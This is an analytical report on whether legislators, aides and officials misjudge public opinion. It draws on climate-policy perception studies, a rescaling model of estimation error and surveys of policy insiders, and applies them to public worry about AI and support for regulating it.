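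In an experiment on the American public, researchers told a random group that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. Support for the agreement with China rose by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 10. This is good evidence that people's beliefs about others' opinions can affect their own, but the effect was small. It is weak evidence of how legislators would respond to news about their constituents, since the participants were members of the public learning about people in another country.

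Later studies put similar questions to elected politicians. For *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain* (2026), Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues emailed 6,074 German politicians at every level of government. They received 1,599 replies, some of which staff may have written, and compared them with a representative survey of about 1,000 Germans.

The size of the politicians' error depended on what they were judging. They underestimated public acceptance of climate laws by about 1.5 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary) and of climate taxes by 1.1, both very large gaps. They were much closer on whether people recognized climate-damaging behaviour as a problem, with a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations that disappeared when the researchers weighted the data. They also judged fairly accurately how much people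 wanted government support in changing such behaviour.

On one question, the size of the error also depended on which poll the researchers treated as the truth. When asked how many Germans would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, the politicians guessed 29 points too low compared with one national survey and 56 points too low compared with another. Both surveys show that the politicians guessed too low, but the size of the error remains unclear. *Oxford social scientists find policymakers underestimate public support for climate action* (2025) reports a 32-point gap, with policymakers estimating that 37% of the public were willing to contribute to climate action, compared with 69% in earlier research.

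British and Belgian politicians underestimated support for climate policies too. *When Politicians Misread the Public* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis by Tanase, covers 100 British MPs and 611 Flemish politicians. According to an article carried by EIC, an energy trade association, the MPs answered in early 2025, and Ipsos had polled the public on the same questions. The politicians underestimated support most among voters of right-wing parties, and so overestimated how polarised the public was. Politicians who opposed a policy made larger errors, but those who supported it still guessed too low on average.

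Sevincer and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that local politicians in Belgium made the same mistake on five of six climate policies. *Responsive nor responsible*, which reports that survey, found that the politicians themselves were only slightly less supportive of the policies than citizens were. Local politicians can therefore hold views fairly close to the public's and still misjudge what the public thinks.

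Unelected officials do not always share politicians' errors. In *Second-Order Beliefs Among Citizens, Elected, and Unelected Political Elites*, Faleide and Nordø surveyed 1,739 Norwegian citizens, 794 local politicians and 1,192 civil servants in central government about whether canteens should have one meat-free day a week to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. They randomly assigned people in each group to give either their own opinion or their view of what most Norwegians thought, so that nobody's answer to one question could influence their answer to the other.

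Among citizens, 52% supported the idea. But 74% of the politicians wrongly thought that most Norwegians opposed it, compared with 61% of citizens and 55% of civil servants. Faleide and Nordø conclude that politicians and civil servants both underestimate support more than citizens do, but for civil servants this is true only after adjusting for age, education, political views and other characteristics. The adjustment helps to show whether holding office is linked to misjudging the public, but the unadjusted figures are more useful for predicting what officials will do, because officials act on the beliefs they actually have.

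Because support was only 52%, politicians who misjudged which side had the majority may have been only slightly wrong. The question offered two answers and no percentages, so a politician who would have guessed 48% support would have given the same answer as one who thought almost everybody was opposed.

Climate officials can overestimate the public's confidence that existing policy will work, even while they underestimate its willingness to act on climate change. Berger (2026) asked citizens of 12 European Union countries how far they expected the Union to cut its emissions by 2030. Their average answer was 43%, well short of the 55% target, and policymakers and experts underestimated this scepticism.

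### What may carry over to AI

None of Broockman and Skovron's nine issues concerned technology. The proposals in the Belgian, Canadian, German and Swiss interviews covered redistribution, workers' rights, pensions, immigration, and social questions such as euthanasia. Applying these findings to AI is therefore an extrapolation.

The size of the errors is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Politicians were off by an average of 15 to 20 points in countries with very different electoral systems and on many kinds of issue. A legislator who guessed 18 points too low would put the share of Americans wanting more regulation of AI at 50%, instead of the 68% Annenberg found, and conclude that the public was evenly divided. If 39% expected AI to harm the country, an error of the same size could lead a legislator to think that only a fifth of the public was pessimistic, or that well over half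 was.

Politicians could misjudge opinion on AI by more than they misjudge it on other issues. Broockman and Skovron expected politicians to be especially accurate in their 2014 survey, because most of the issues it covered were prominent and opinion on them had been fairly stable. AI is newer, so legislators have had less time to learn what voters think of it. Opinion on AI seems to vary little between districts, so a good national poll would help them judge it. But when Walgrave and colleagues asked politicians about national or regional opinion on prominent issues, the politicians still missed by nearly 18 points.

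The German climate results suggest that legislators may judge worry about AI more accurately than support for regulating it. Worry is easy to notice in conversation and in the news, but it is harder to tell whether worried people would accept a particular law and its costs. A legislator could therefore be right that most constituents are uneasy about AI but wrong to assume that they would resist new rules.

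The direction of the errors is less likely to carry over to AI, because politicians can overestimate their constituents' conservatism only on issues with a recognizable conservative side. AI regulation has one to some extent, since Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want more of it. If legislators treat it like other business regulation, they will probably underestimate support for it, Republican legislators more than Democratic ones. The British MPs' tendency to exaggerate differences between party electorates also suggests underestimation, because a legislator who expected the usual partisan gap would most underestimate support among Republican voters.

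Worry about AI barely differs by party, so a belief that voters are generally conservative gives a legislator little reason to guess either too high or too low. The Canadian and German errors on immigration are a reason not to assume a direction of error, even on issues with clear left and right positions. Berger's finding is a closer parallel because it also concerns public pessimism about the future. It suggests that officials might underestimate worry about AI, but it is a single result on another subject.

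## How much of the measured error comes from the way it is measured?

Politicians' estimates of public opinion are off by about 18 percentage points on average, but ordinary people's estimates of the share of immigrants or pensioners in their country can be off by almost as much. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) argues that most of this error arises when people turn a rough impression into a number. If so, a survey could find that legislators underestimate worry about AI by a wide margin even if they have no misconception specific to AI.

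### Why unsure people guess towards the middle

When YouGov asked Americans to guess the size of 43 groups, the average guess for transgender adults was 21%, while the true figure was 0.6%. Landy and colleagues found that people overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones for groups as different as Muslims, Christians, voters and people over 65, although researchers and journalists often blame such errors on fear of a group or its prominence in the media. In a 2014 survey of 11,527 people in 14 countries, average guesses fit this pattern on 95 of 98 items.

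They argue that people who are unsure of a share combine what they know about it with what they expect shares to be in general. This can be sensible. A legislator whose last ten visitors all worried about AI would be right to guess that fewer than 100% of constituents do.

The model uses odds, which compare the people who hold a view with those who don't. If 80% are worried, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Taking logarithms gives the log-odds, and the model is then a weighted average:

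log-odds of the estimate = g × log-odds of the true share + (1 − g) × log-odds of a prior guess

The prior guess is the estimate someone would give for a share they knew nothing about. The weight g runs from 0, for someone who relies entirely on the prior guess, to 1, for someone who relies entirely on what they know. The formula assumes that the person's underlying impression is accurate, so all the error it predicts comes from rescaling.

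Allowing for rescaling cut the typical error in the 14-country survey from 17 points to 6. In a second survey, which asked 38,339 Europeans about the foreign-born population, it cut the error from 9 points to 5. It also changed the apparent direction of some errors. Respondents in every country in the first survey overestimated the immigrant population, but in most countries they gave lower figures than the rescaling model predicted for a group of that size.

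*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. People made the same errors about groups with no political meaning, such as Americans who own a washing machine. These studies concern the public's estimates of group sizes, so applying them to politicians' estimates of opinion is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

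### A worked example for AI

Suppose 80% of a district is worried about AI, and its legislator has a prior of 50% and a g of 0.5. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so the second term disappears. The g of 0.5 halves the log-odds of the true share, which means taking the square root of the odds, so they fall from 4 to 2. Odds of 2 correspond to 67%, so the legislator underestimates worry by 13 points without any bias about AI.

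If only 20% were worried, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and the same legislator would guess 33%, 13 points too high. A researcher who saw only this case might conclude that legislators exaggerate public worry, whereas the first case alone might suggest that they play it down.

### Telling rescaling from bias

Researchers can separate rescaling from real bias by asking about shares on both sides of 50%. Rescaling makes people underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones, whereas real bias pushes estimates in one political direction whatever the size of the share.

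*Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes surveys on climate change by Kevin Tiede and his co-authors, covering more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. Participants underestimated support for popular climate policies and overestimated it for unpopular ones. In one survey, 4% of participants gave money to an environmental charity when they had the chance, but the average guess was 23%. Rescaling, the tendency to shift estimates toward the middle of the scale, didn't account for everything, since people who discussed climate change more often gave higher estimates whether the true figure was high or low.

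The prior could be well below 50%. In the same survey, 37% said they were willing to donate and the average guess was 34%, whereas rescaling towards 50% would have pushed the average guess above 37%. A prior of about 33% and a g of about 0.2 would reproduce both the 34% and the 23%, though two figures are too few to test the model.

A low prior can even pull an estimate below 50% when the true figure is above it. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies. Americans guessed about 40%, according to Financial Advisor. Rescaling towards 50% can't produce guesses that low, but a prior of 33% and a g of 0.2 would give estimates of 40% to 43%. An average guess that mistakes a majority for a minority is therefore weaker evidence of bias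 than it seems.

Rescaling toward a single prior cannot explain the errors of American state politicians. An estimate produced by rescaling always lies between the true share and the prior. Broockman and Skovron found that 57% of people in the average district supported a ban on assault rifles, while politicians guessed 39%, so the prior would have to be 39% or lower. But 38% supported letting police question suspected undocumented immigrants, and politicians guessed 50%, so the prior would have to be 50% or higher. Both errors make the public look more conservative than it is. Politicians might start from a lower prior for liberal proposals than for conservative ones, but that would itself be a form of overestimating conservatism.

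Differences between the parties are also hard to explain by rescaling alone. Two candidates who know the same district equally well should give the same estimate. A less certain Republican should guess closer to the prior, but Republicans' guesses went past it. Even in districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republicans thought on average that residents opposed it by three to one, which implies about 25% support, below even a prior of 33%.

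*Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2023) used both liberal and conservative proposals and still found that politicians overestimated how conservative voters were on most issues.

Some psychologists also doubt that rescaling fully explains the public's errors. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) describes experiments in which 45% of the faces shown to participants were Black, but their average estimate was above 50%. When a minority made up 25% of the faces, participants overestimated it more if it was Black than if it was white. Kardosh and Sklar argue that people notice and remember members of minorities more, so part of the error arises before people are asked for an estimate. They accept that rescaling probably also contributes.

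### Asking politicians for more than one number

Asking for a single figure may make politicians look less knowledgeable than they are. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) tested this in *Beyond the mean* with 788 Canadian municipal politicians. Each politician placed the average constituent on a left–right scale from 0 to 10, and also spread 20 tokens along the same scale, each representing 5% of residents. The order of the two tasks was random.

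When politicians gave a single figure, they placed constituents 0.67 points too far to the right on average. The average position of their tokens was only 0.19 points too far to the right, so the error fell by more than half. For comparison, Canadian men and women differ by about 0.5 points on this scale.

Politicians who were randomly assigned to place the tokens first then gave better single figures, which accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Dias and colleagues conclude that placing the tokens made politicians think harder, as they would in their work. They attribute the rest to the format, which lets politicians describe different groups of constituents without averaging them. Some of the gain could also be mechanical, because spreading tokens along a scale tends to pull their average towards the middle, where many municipalities may be.

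Right-leaning politicians still placed constituents too far to the right when they used the tokens. Politicians of all kinds tended to start with constituents like themselves and then add too many conservatives. These two errors roughly cancelled out for left-leaning politicians but added up for right-leaning ones.

The experiment measured average ideology, so it doesn't show that an 18-point error in estimating the share who support a policy would also fall by half. It does suggest that a survey on AI should ask legislators how many constituents are very worried, somewhat worried and not worried, instead of asking only for a single percentage.

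### Do ordinary voters make the same error?

If voters also think the public is more conservative than it is, the error can't come only from holding office. *Conservative bias in perceptions of public opinion among citizens* (Fornaro, 2025) surveyed 1,536 American adults in February 2023 on whether they supported access to abortion in seven circumstances, and what they thought Americans in general believed. Respondents underestimated public support in five of the seven.

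The errors were small. On a scale from −3 to 3, average support for access when a woman is unmarried was 0.11 (slightly in favour), and people thought it was −0.07 (slightly against). By comparison, many of the politicians' errors in the previous section were large.

People who called themselves "pro-life" accounted for most of the underestimation, which suggests that they projected their own views onto others. Yet both they and people who called themselves "pro-choice" knew that their own views were further from the average than most people's. A legislator who is relaxed about AI could likewise know that constituents worry more and still underestimate how much more. But abortion is far more partisan than AI, and Fornaro expects such biases to be weaker on issues less tied to people's identities.

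### Who answers, and what counts as the truth

Only about one in five of the politicians contacted for the American and Canadian surveys took part. If those who took part know their voters unusually well or badly, the surveys will understate or overstate the average error among politicians.

In the figures from Pilet and colleagues, though, politicians were about as likely to overestimate how conservative the public was where few took part as where most did. The share who overestimated was 91% in Flanders, where 77% took part, and 92% in Canada, where 17% did. Participation could matter more in a survey announced as being about AI, which might attract legislators who already follow the subject. Researchers could reduce that risk by putting the AI questions in a broader survey.

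The estimates of district opinion used as the "true" figures contain errors too. They can miss unusually high worry in a district, so a legislator who reports it correctly may appear to exaggerate. But when Dias and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, Canadian politicians still placed constituents too far to the right on average.

How a study treats people without an opinion can also create error, but much less than using a differently worded poll as the benchmark could. Pilet and colleagues left out these people, whose answers made up between 3% and 14% of the total, when calculating the public's figures, and told politicians to ignore them as well. In Annenberg's summer survey, 39% of all adults expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. Leaving out the 8% who were unsure raises the figure to 42%, so a researcher who didn't say which figure legislators should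 estimate could create a three-point error.

### How large would an error on AI have to be?

If 68% of people wanted more regulation and legislators guessed 50% on average, the gap would show that legislators didn't know how many people wanted it, but not that they leaned towards thinking the public opposed it. Legislators who were completely uncertain and had a prior of 50% would also guess 50%. The table applies the model to Annenberg's summer figures, first with moderate uncertainty and a prior of 50%, then with greater uncertainty and a prior of 33%.

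| Opinion | True share | Estimate with prior 50%, g = 0.5 | Estimate with prior 33%, g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 59% | 40% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the country | 39% | 44% | 34% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the country | 18% | 32% | 30% |
| Government has done too much to regulate AI | 8% | 23% | 26% |

On the first question, legislators could miss by 28 points through uncertainty alone, so only an average guess below about a third would be clear evidence of bias. On the second question, an average guess of 25% would be clear evidence of bias even though it is only 14 points too low, because neither set of assumptions would produce it.

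Researchers could detect smaller biases by asking the same legislators to estimate several unrelated shares, including some with no political content. They could use those answers to estimate the legislators' prior and g, predict their answers on AI, and treat only the difference between the predicted and actual answers as possible bias. Landy and colleagues' model missed by 5 or 6 points even when it fitted well, and Annenberg's national figures have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a difference of 5 points would mean little. A difference of 10 points or more, in the same political direction on several AI questions, would be good evidence that legislators misjudge the public on AI in particular.

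A smaller error could still matter if legislators act on it. Landy and colleagues leave open whether people act on the numbers they give or on the impressions behind them. A legislator who answers "50%" may still sense that most constituents want regulation, and vote accordingly. But if the legislator believes the district is evenly split, they may feel free to vote either way, even if the mistake comes entirely from rescaling.

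## What do surveys of policymakers show about how they read the public on AI?

No survey appears to have asked officials what share of their constituents worry about AI, or want it regulated, and then compared the answers with polls. Most surveys of policymakers on AI ask for their own views. The closest test came in April 2026, when a survey asked senior congressional staff which issues would matter most to voters. Very few named AI, and a poll of voters from the same month suggests they were right to leave it out. But the question was about AI's importance relative to other issues, so the answers don't show whether staff know how many people worry about it.

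A direct test would be easy to write. A researcher could use the question from Broockman and Skovron's *What Politicians Believe About Their Constituents*, replace a statement such as "same-sex marriage should be legal" with "government has done too little to regulate AI", and compare the answers with estimates of district opinion. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues have already asked senior congressional staff about constituents' opinions on other issues, so staff will answer questions of this kind.

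### What congressional staff think matters to voters

Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, regularly surveys senior aides with the public affairs firm LSG. The April survey ran from April 6 to 24, according to Punchbowl News' *Democratic Hill aides*. It asked "What issues do you believe will be MOST important to Americans" as they decided how to vote in the midterms, and let each aide choose three. Of the aides surveyed, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, 74% chose the economy, and 6% chose AI and data centres, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*.

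The 6% is the share of staff who chose AI, not their estimate of how many voters cared about it. The result would have been 0% if every aide had believed that no voters were worried about AI, but also if every aide had believed that 80% were worried and that three other issues would matter more to them.

The published results don't give the number of aides who took part, but other editions suggest it was small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) had 85 respondents, 41 Democrats and 44 Republicans, and Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2024), from June of that year, had 148. In those samples, 6% would be about five people and nine people, respectively. Even if the aides were a random sample, the true share among all senior staff could be anywhere from about 3% to 13%, and they were not, because aides sign up to take part.

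The difference between the parties means little for the same reason. Among aides, 7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans chose AI, which in a sample like November's would be three Democrats and two Republicans. The results table also contains at least one mistake. It lists crime at 9% overall but 2% among Democrats and 6% among Republicans, and an overall figure can't be higher than both of its parts. A Republican figure of 16% would fit.

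To judge whether the aides were right, we can compare their answers with a poll from April, published by Puck (2026), in which voters chose the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country. The table shows the issues that appear in both surveys, under slightly different names.

| Issue | Staff who put it in voters' top three | Voters who put it in their own top two |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 93% | 46% |
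| The economy | 74% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 37% | 12% |
| National security | 23% | 10% |
| Immigration | 18% | 13% |
| Crime | 9% | 8% |
| AI | 6% | 3% |
| Democracy | 5% | 24% |

The percentages in the two columns measure different things, so only the rankings can be compared. AI is near the bottom of both columns. In Puck's full list of 16 issues, it tied with drug abuse for twelfth place. The 94% of aides who left AI out of voters' top three were therefore right.

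That answer was easy to get right, though, because an aide who had never thought about how voters saw AI would also have left it out. The aides did badly on democracy, where the right answer was less obvious. Only 5% expected it to be among voters' top three issues, but it came third in Puck's poll and was still among voters' main concerns in November. The aides also seem to have overlooked corruption, which came second in that poll. Corruption doesn't appear in the staff results, and the issues that do appear account for 294 of the 300 percentage points available, so at most about 6% of aides can have chosen it.

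Some aides may have thought that voters would tell a pollster they cared about democracy and then vote on prices. That would be reasonable, and the same could be true of AI. But this distinction makes the staff survey harder to check against Puck's poll, because the aides were predicting what would decide votes, while the poll's respondents were saying what mattered to the country.

AI was gaining importance when the aides answered. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared in March for the climate coalition America Is All In, ranked 40 issues by having people repeatedly pick the most and least important from short lists (a method called maxdiff). AI came 30th but was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. By late August, candidates in both parties were increasingly running advertisements against data centres, according to Brookings'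 *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

Even so, the aides' prediction held up in November. In the post-election polls described earlier, AI ranked well behind the cost of living however the question was asked. Mesa (2026) writes in *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* that the Democrats "leaned on AI skepticism" to win the midterms, but a party can campaign on an issue that is not among voters' top three. Punchbowl News does not seem to have repeated its question to staff after April, so it is unclear whether they noticed the growing opposition to data centres over the summer.

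In Punchbowl News's April survey, 11% of the aides thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress (18% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats), while 43% expected Congress to pass protections for children online. In a 2024 edition of the survey, 13% thought AI regulation was likely to pass that year.

Staff may believe that voters want AI regulated despite these low figures. An aide may know that most voters want new rules and still expect the parties to disagree about what the rules should be, or whether they should override state laws. An aide could also expect a bill to pass because industry wants it, so a survey has to ask staff about voters directly to find out what they believe about them.

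### What officials think of AI themselves

There is more evidence about officials' own opinions on AI than about how they read the public's. It can show whether officials and the public want similar things, but not whether either group knows how similar their views are.

The largest of these surveys, *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), polled 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Chance could explain a difference of about six points in samples of this size, so the 18-point rise almost certainly reflects a real change, unless different kinds of officials answered in the second year.

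Support was stronger among Democrats in both years, but Republican officials moved to majority support between the two surveys. Many officials also felt they knew too little about AI to make decisions about it. Officials may have changed their minds because constituents were raising the subject, or because they had read the same news as the public. The survey had no question about what officials thought residents wanted, so it can't show which explanation is right. If officials' views could change by 18 points in a year, figures from 2023 are a poor guide to what they think at the end of 2026.

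For an earlier survey, reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and invited them to answer questions about state AI policy. In all, 129 legislative offices in 44 states took part. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole, except that it had slightly more Republicans. But fewer than 2% of those invited took part, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than most legislators.

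The survey asked legislators whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, how they would trade off ethics and human rights against innovation, and which uses of AI they wanted to regulate. Jacobson and colleagues took many of the questions word for word from an earlier study of the public and experts, so the survey comes close to pairing legislators' own opinions with the public's. But it didn't ask legislators to guess how the public had answered. That would have provided the missing test of their perceptions, though the results would be outdated by now.

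They found broad support for AI policy in both parties, including for some kinds of regulation that might have seemed controversial. To explain this support, they combined the survey with four case studies of laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. Neither party yet had a settled position on AI, some industries that AI was disrupting wanted action, and legislators in both parties deferred to experts such as academics, whom they saw as neutral.

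Supporters of AI laws could also choose which policy area to present a bill under, a practice Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". A bill about algorithms can be presented as a consumer protection, criminal justice or employment bill, and some of these subjects divide the parties much more than others. Agreement became harder to reach as AI became linked to subjects that already divided the parties, lobbying became better organized and the proposals became tougher.

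The case studies cover only laws that passed, so they may make agreement between the parties look more common than it was. They would not include a legislature where the parties fought over an AI bill and rejected it. Jacobson and colleagues chose regulatory laws because these are a harder test of agreement than bills that only set up a task force, but that choice does not correct for the missing failed bills.

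Their account also suggests a problem with asking legislators how many constituents "worry about AI." If legislators deal with AI as part of insurance one week and policing the next, the question may bring different uses to mind for different legislators. Voters' opinions on particular uses also don't always follow the usual party lines. Jacobson and colleagues cite research in which Democrats were more willing than Republicans to support controversial police uses of AI, such as predicting where crime will happen, although Democrats trust the police less. A legislator who knew only how each party's voters felt about the police would probably guess the opposite. Researchers should therefore ask about specific uses as well as AI in general.

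More recent surveys of congressional aides ask about particular policies. In CNCT's Capitol Pulse poll, 57% of aides favoured a combination of federal and state rules on AI, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. Another 37% wanted only federal rules, which was President Trump's position, and 3% wanted only state rules. Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid for AI* reported the result on February 3, 2026. Neither account gives how many aides responded, so results for small groups are especially hard to assess, such as the 77% of Republican women who favoured the combination.

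In Annenberg's survey, 52% of the public said the federal government should take the lead. Comparing this with the 37% figure for aides reveals little about whether aides want less federal control than voters do, because the two questions are too different. Someone who favours a combination of federal and state rules could also want the federal government to lead. The third of the public who were unsure also make the comparison harder.

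In another Capitol Pulse survey, 86% of aides thought regulating AI was a job for government first, HillFaith reported. The figure was 96% among those working for Democrats and 77% among those working for Republicans, and the rest chose private industry. But 63% of aides opposed the government owning stakes in AI companies, according to HillFaith. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) surveyed its members and announced that a supermajority opposed attaching preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

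This evidence suggests that many people in Congress want AI regulated, as most voters do. But they may not know that voters agree with them. In Mildenberger and Tingley's climate survey, congressional staff often didn't know that voters shared their views on climate. An aide who favours AI rules could think of them as a specialist concern that constituents don't share, and advise the member to spend time on something else.

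Aides also differ from the people their bosses represent. Aides are 27 years old on average, according to the Institute for Family Studies, and Annenberg found that adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm the country. But some policy staff use AI for their work. In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, 27% said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Among the public, heavy users of AI are much less pessimistic about it than people who never use it. This evidence doesn't show whether aides as a group are more or less worried than voters, let alone what they believe voters think.

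### Comparing policy insiders with voters

In April 2025, POLITICO and the Citrin Center at the University of California, Berkeley asked 1,025 registered voters in California and 718 "policy influencers" (people who work in policy) the same questions about AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *California Voters Are Straying From Their Dem Leaders, Poll Finds* reported that half of the voters thought AI was harming traditional jobs, compared with 58% of the influencers. But 34% of voters thought AI was likely to displace workers, compared with about 25% of influencers.

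The insiders were more pessimistic than voters on one question and less pessimistic on the other. Jack Citrin, the political scientist who co-directed the poll, pointed out that people who work in policy tend to know more about AI and to have more secure jobs. He told POLITICO that he didn't expect any of them to lose their job to AI. His explanation makes most sense if people answered the second question with their own jobs in mind.

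Both differences are only slightly larger than sampling error could produce, and they are small compared with those on other issues in the same poll. Influencers were 20 points more likely than voters to support California's "sanctuary" policies on immigration (80% to 60%), and 37 points more likely to support its vehicle emissions rules (82% to 45%). Californian influencers and voters had fairly similar opinions on AI, at least in early 2025.

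The pollsters ran a second pair of surveys that summer, of 1,445 voters and 512 policy influencers who subscribe to POLITICO's professional news service. *Poll shows California policy influencers want harsher social media laws than voters* (2025) reports that the influencers were more supportive than voters of new controls on social media. For example, 75% of the influencers supported fact-checking posts. The finding is about social media, not AI, but it is a reason not to assume that insiders always want less regulation of technology than the public does.

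That survey also asked voters about AI. *California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025) reports that 58% of Republicans said they would trust American technology companies to make good decisions about developing and regulating AI, compared with 43% of Democrats. Amy Lerman, who directs the Possibility Lab at Berkeley, called this "a real cultural reversal", since Republicans had long seen Silicon Valley as hostile to them. A politician relying on what voters thought of technology companies a few years earlier could easily have assumed that Democrats were the more trusting party. The poll didn't ask politicians, so we don't know how many would have made that mistake.

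None of these differences between insiders and voters measures misperception. The reason is clearest when the difference is split into two parts:

own view − public's view = (own view − estimate of public's view) + (estimate of public's view − public's view)

The first term on the right is how far insiders think their views differ from the public's. The second is their signed error in estimating the public's views. Surveying insiders only about their own views gives the sum of the two terms, but not either term separately.

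On the question about traditional jobs, for example, 58% of influencers and 50% of voters thought AI was doing harm, a difference of 8 points. The published results don't include influencers' guesses of how many voters agreed. The next table uses invented guesses to show what the signed error would be.

| Influencers' average guess about voters | How far they think they differ from voters | Signed error |
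|---|---|---|
| 30% | +28 | −20 |
| 50% | +8 | 0 |
| 58% | 0 | +8 |
| 70% | −12 | +20 |

The two parts add up to 8 in every row. The published results would be the same whether the influencers knew exactly what voters thought or were off by 20 points in either direction.

Sharing the public's views doesn't prove that policymakers read the public accurately, either. The Belgian local politicians described earlier would have seemed well in touch with the public on climate policy if they had given only their own views.

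Adding the missing question to a survey like California's would cost little. The British climate study used a sample of 100 MPs, so a useful comparison doesn't need a much larger sample than Punchbowl News gets. Researchers could also ask each person only one of the two questions, as Faleide and Nordø did in Norway, though that requires a larger sample.

Another way to look for a gap is to study how governments use the opinions people send them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines who took part in official consultations on AI, whether governments tried to reach a broad range of people, and whether they showed that they had used the responses. According to its subtitle, policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens' concerns. Even if that is right, it is evidence about how officials respond to the public, and officials who ignore the comments may still know from polls what most people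 think. Reading every comment carefully could also mislead an official about what most people want, because people who respond to a consultation are rarely typical of the public.

In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 American adults. Pew found that 79% of the experts thought Americans interacted with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of the adults said they did. Most experts appear to have greatly overestimated how much the public uses AI.

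Some of that gap may come from what each group counts as AI. An expert may include the software that filters spam or chooses the next video, which many people use every day without thinking of it as AI. The experts were also describing people in general, not estimating what percentage of adults would give each answer, so the gap between 79% and 27% doesn't mean they misjudged the public's answers by 52 points. The gap also concerns how often people use AI, not how much they worry about it.

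*Lost in Translation* argues that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it. An official who adopted these experts' impression of the public would think people knowingly use AI all day. Because heavy users are less pessimistic about AI, that official might also expect the public to be less worried than it is. No survey has tested whether officials reason this way.

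## Why might policymakers misread the public on AI?

Studies of other issues suggest three main reasons why politicians misread voters: they assume voters agree with them, rely on a fixed image of the public, or generalize from the people they happen to hear from. No study appears to have tested any of these explanations on AI. Each could make officials overestimate or underestimate worry about AI, depending on their own views and who contacts them.

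### Projection

People who don't know what others think tend to assume that others agree with them, a habit called projection or false consensus. A 1931 study found that students who cheated on tests overestimated how many of their classmates had cheated too.

The best evidence that politicians project their own views onto voters comes from Sweden, where researchers have surveyed members of parliament once a term since 1985. In *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, Pereira (2021) used six of these surveys, from 1985 to 2006. At least 94% of members answered each one, so unlike most surveys of politicians, these have almost no self-selection bias. Members said whether a majority of their own party's voters supported various policies. Pereira checked 22,373 of these judgements, on 24 issues, against voters' answers to the same questions in other surveys.

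Members correctly identified the majority view among their party's voters 73% of the time. On five issues that came up in nearly every survey, accuracy fell from 78% in 1985 to 65% in 2006, a decline Pereira doesn't try to explain. In Pereira's model, members who agreed with the majority had a 90% chance of identifying it correctly, while those who disagreed had a 52% chance, barely better than chance alone. The model adjusts for how evenly voters were split, since close questions are harder to judge and also produce more disagreement.

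Some of what looks like projection in surveys could instead be members adopting the views they believe their voters hold. Pereira thinks this plays only a small part, because policymakers' opinions tend to be well informed and hard to change. That argument is weaker for AI, because many local officials in the United States have said they know too little about it to make decisions on it. An official without a settled view may adopt the one voters seem to hold.

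Unelected people who influence policy also project their own views onto the public. Between November 2020 and January 2021, Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, surveyed 3,743 of them, including civil servants, lobbyists and journalists. Respondents gave their own views on several policies and estimated what percentage of the public supported each one. Their estimates missed the results of a poll of 1,098 likely voters by 13.7 points on average, according to Society Today. Strong supporters of a policy overestimated public support by about ten points, and strong opponents underestimated it by about ten points, according to Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, in *A comment on "The people think what I think"*.

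Only 5% of the people invited took part, so the 13.7-point figure may not hold for unelected officials in general. The low response rate is less of a problem for the finding on projection, because it would have to distort the guesses of supporters and opponents in opposite directions. The errors also followed each party's own views. Republicans underestimated the popularity of a wealth tax, which Democrats judged more accurately, and Democrats overestimated support for giving undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship. The Democratic state politicians described earlier, though, usually underestimated support for their own side's positions, so projection may explain the errors of unelected officials better than those of elected ones.

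Projection would make officials underestimate worry about AI only if they worry less than voters do. Suppose 68% of the public wants more regulation, as Annenberg found. If projection caused errors of ten points, an official who strongly agreed would guess 78% and one who strongly disagreed would guess 58%. If half of a legislature strongly agreed, a fifth strongly disagreed and the rest guessed correctly, the average guess would be 71%, three points too high. The surveys of local officials and congressional aides in the previous section found that most of them wanted government to regulate AI. If legislators feel the same way, projection would make them slightly overestimate support for regulation.

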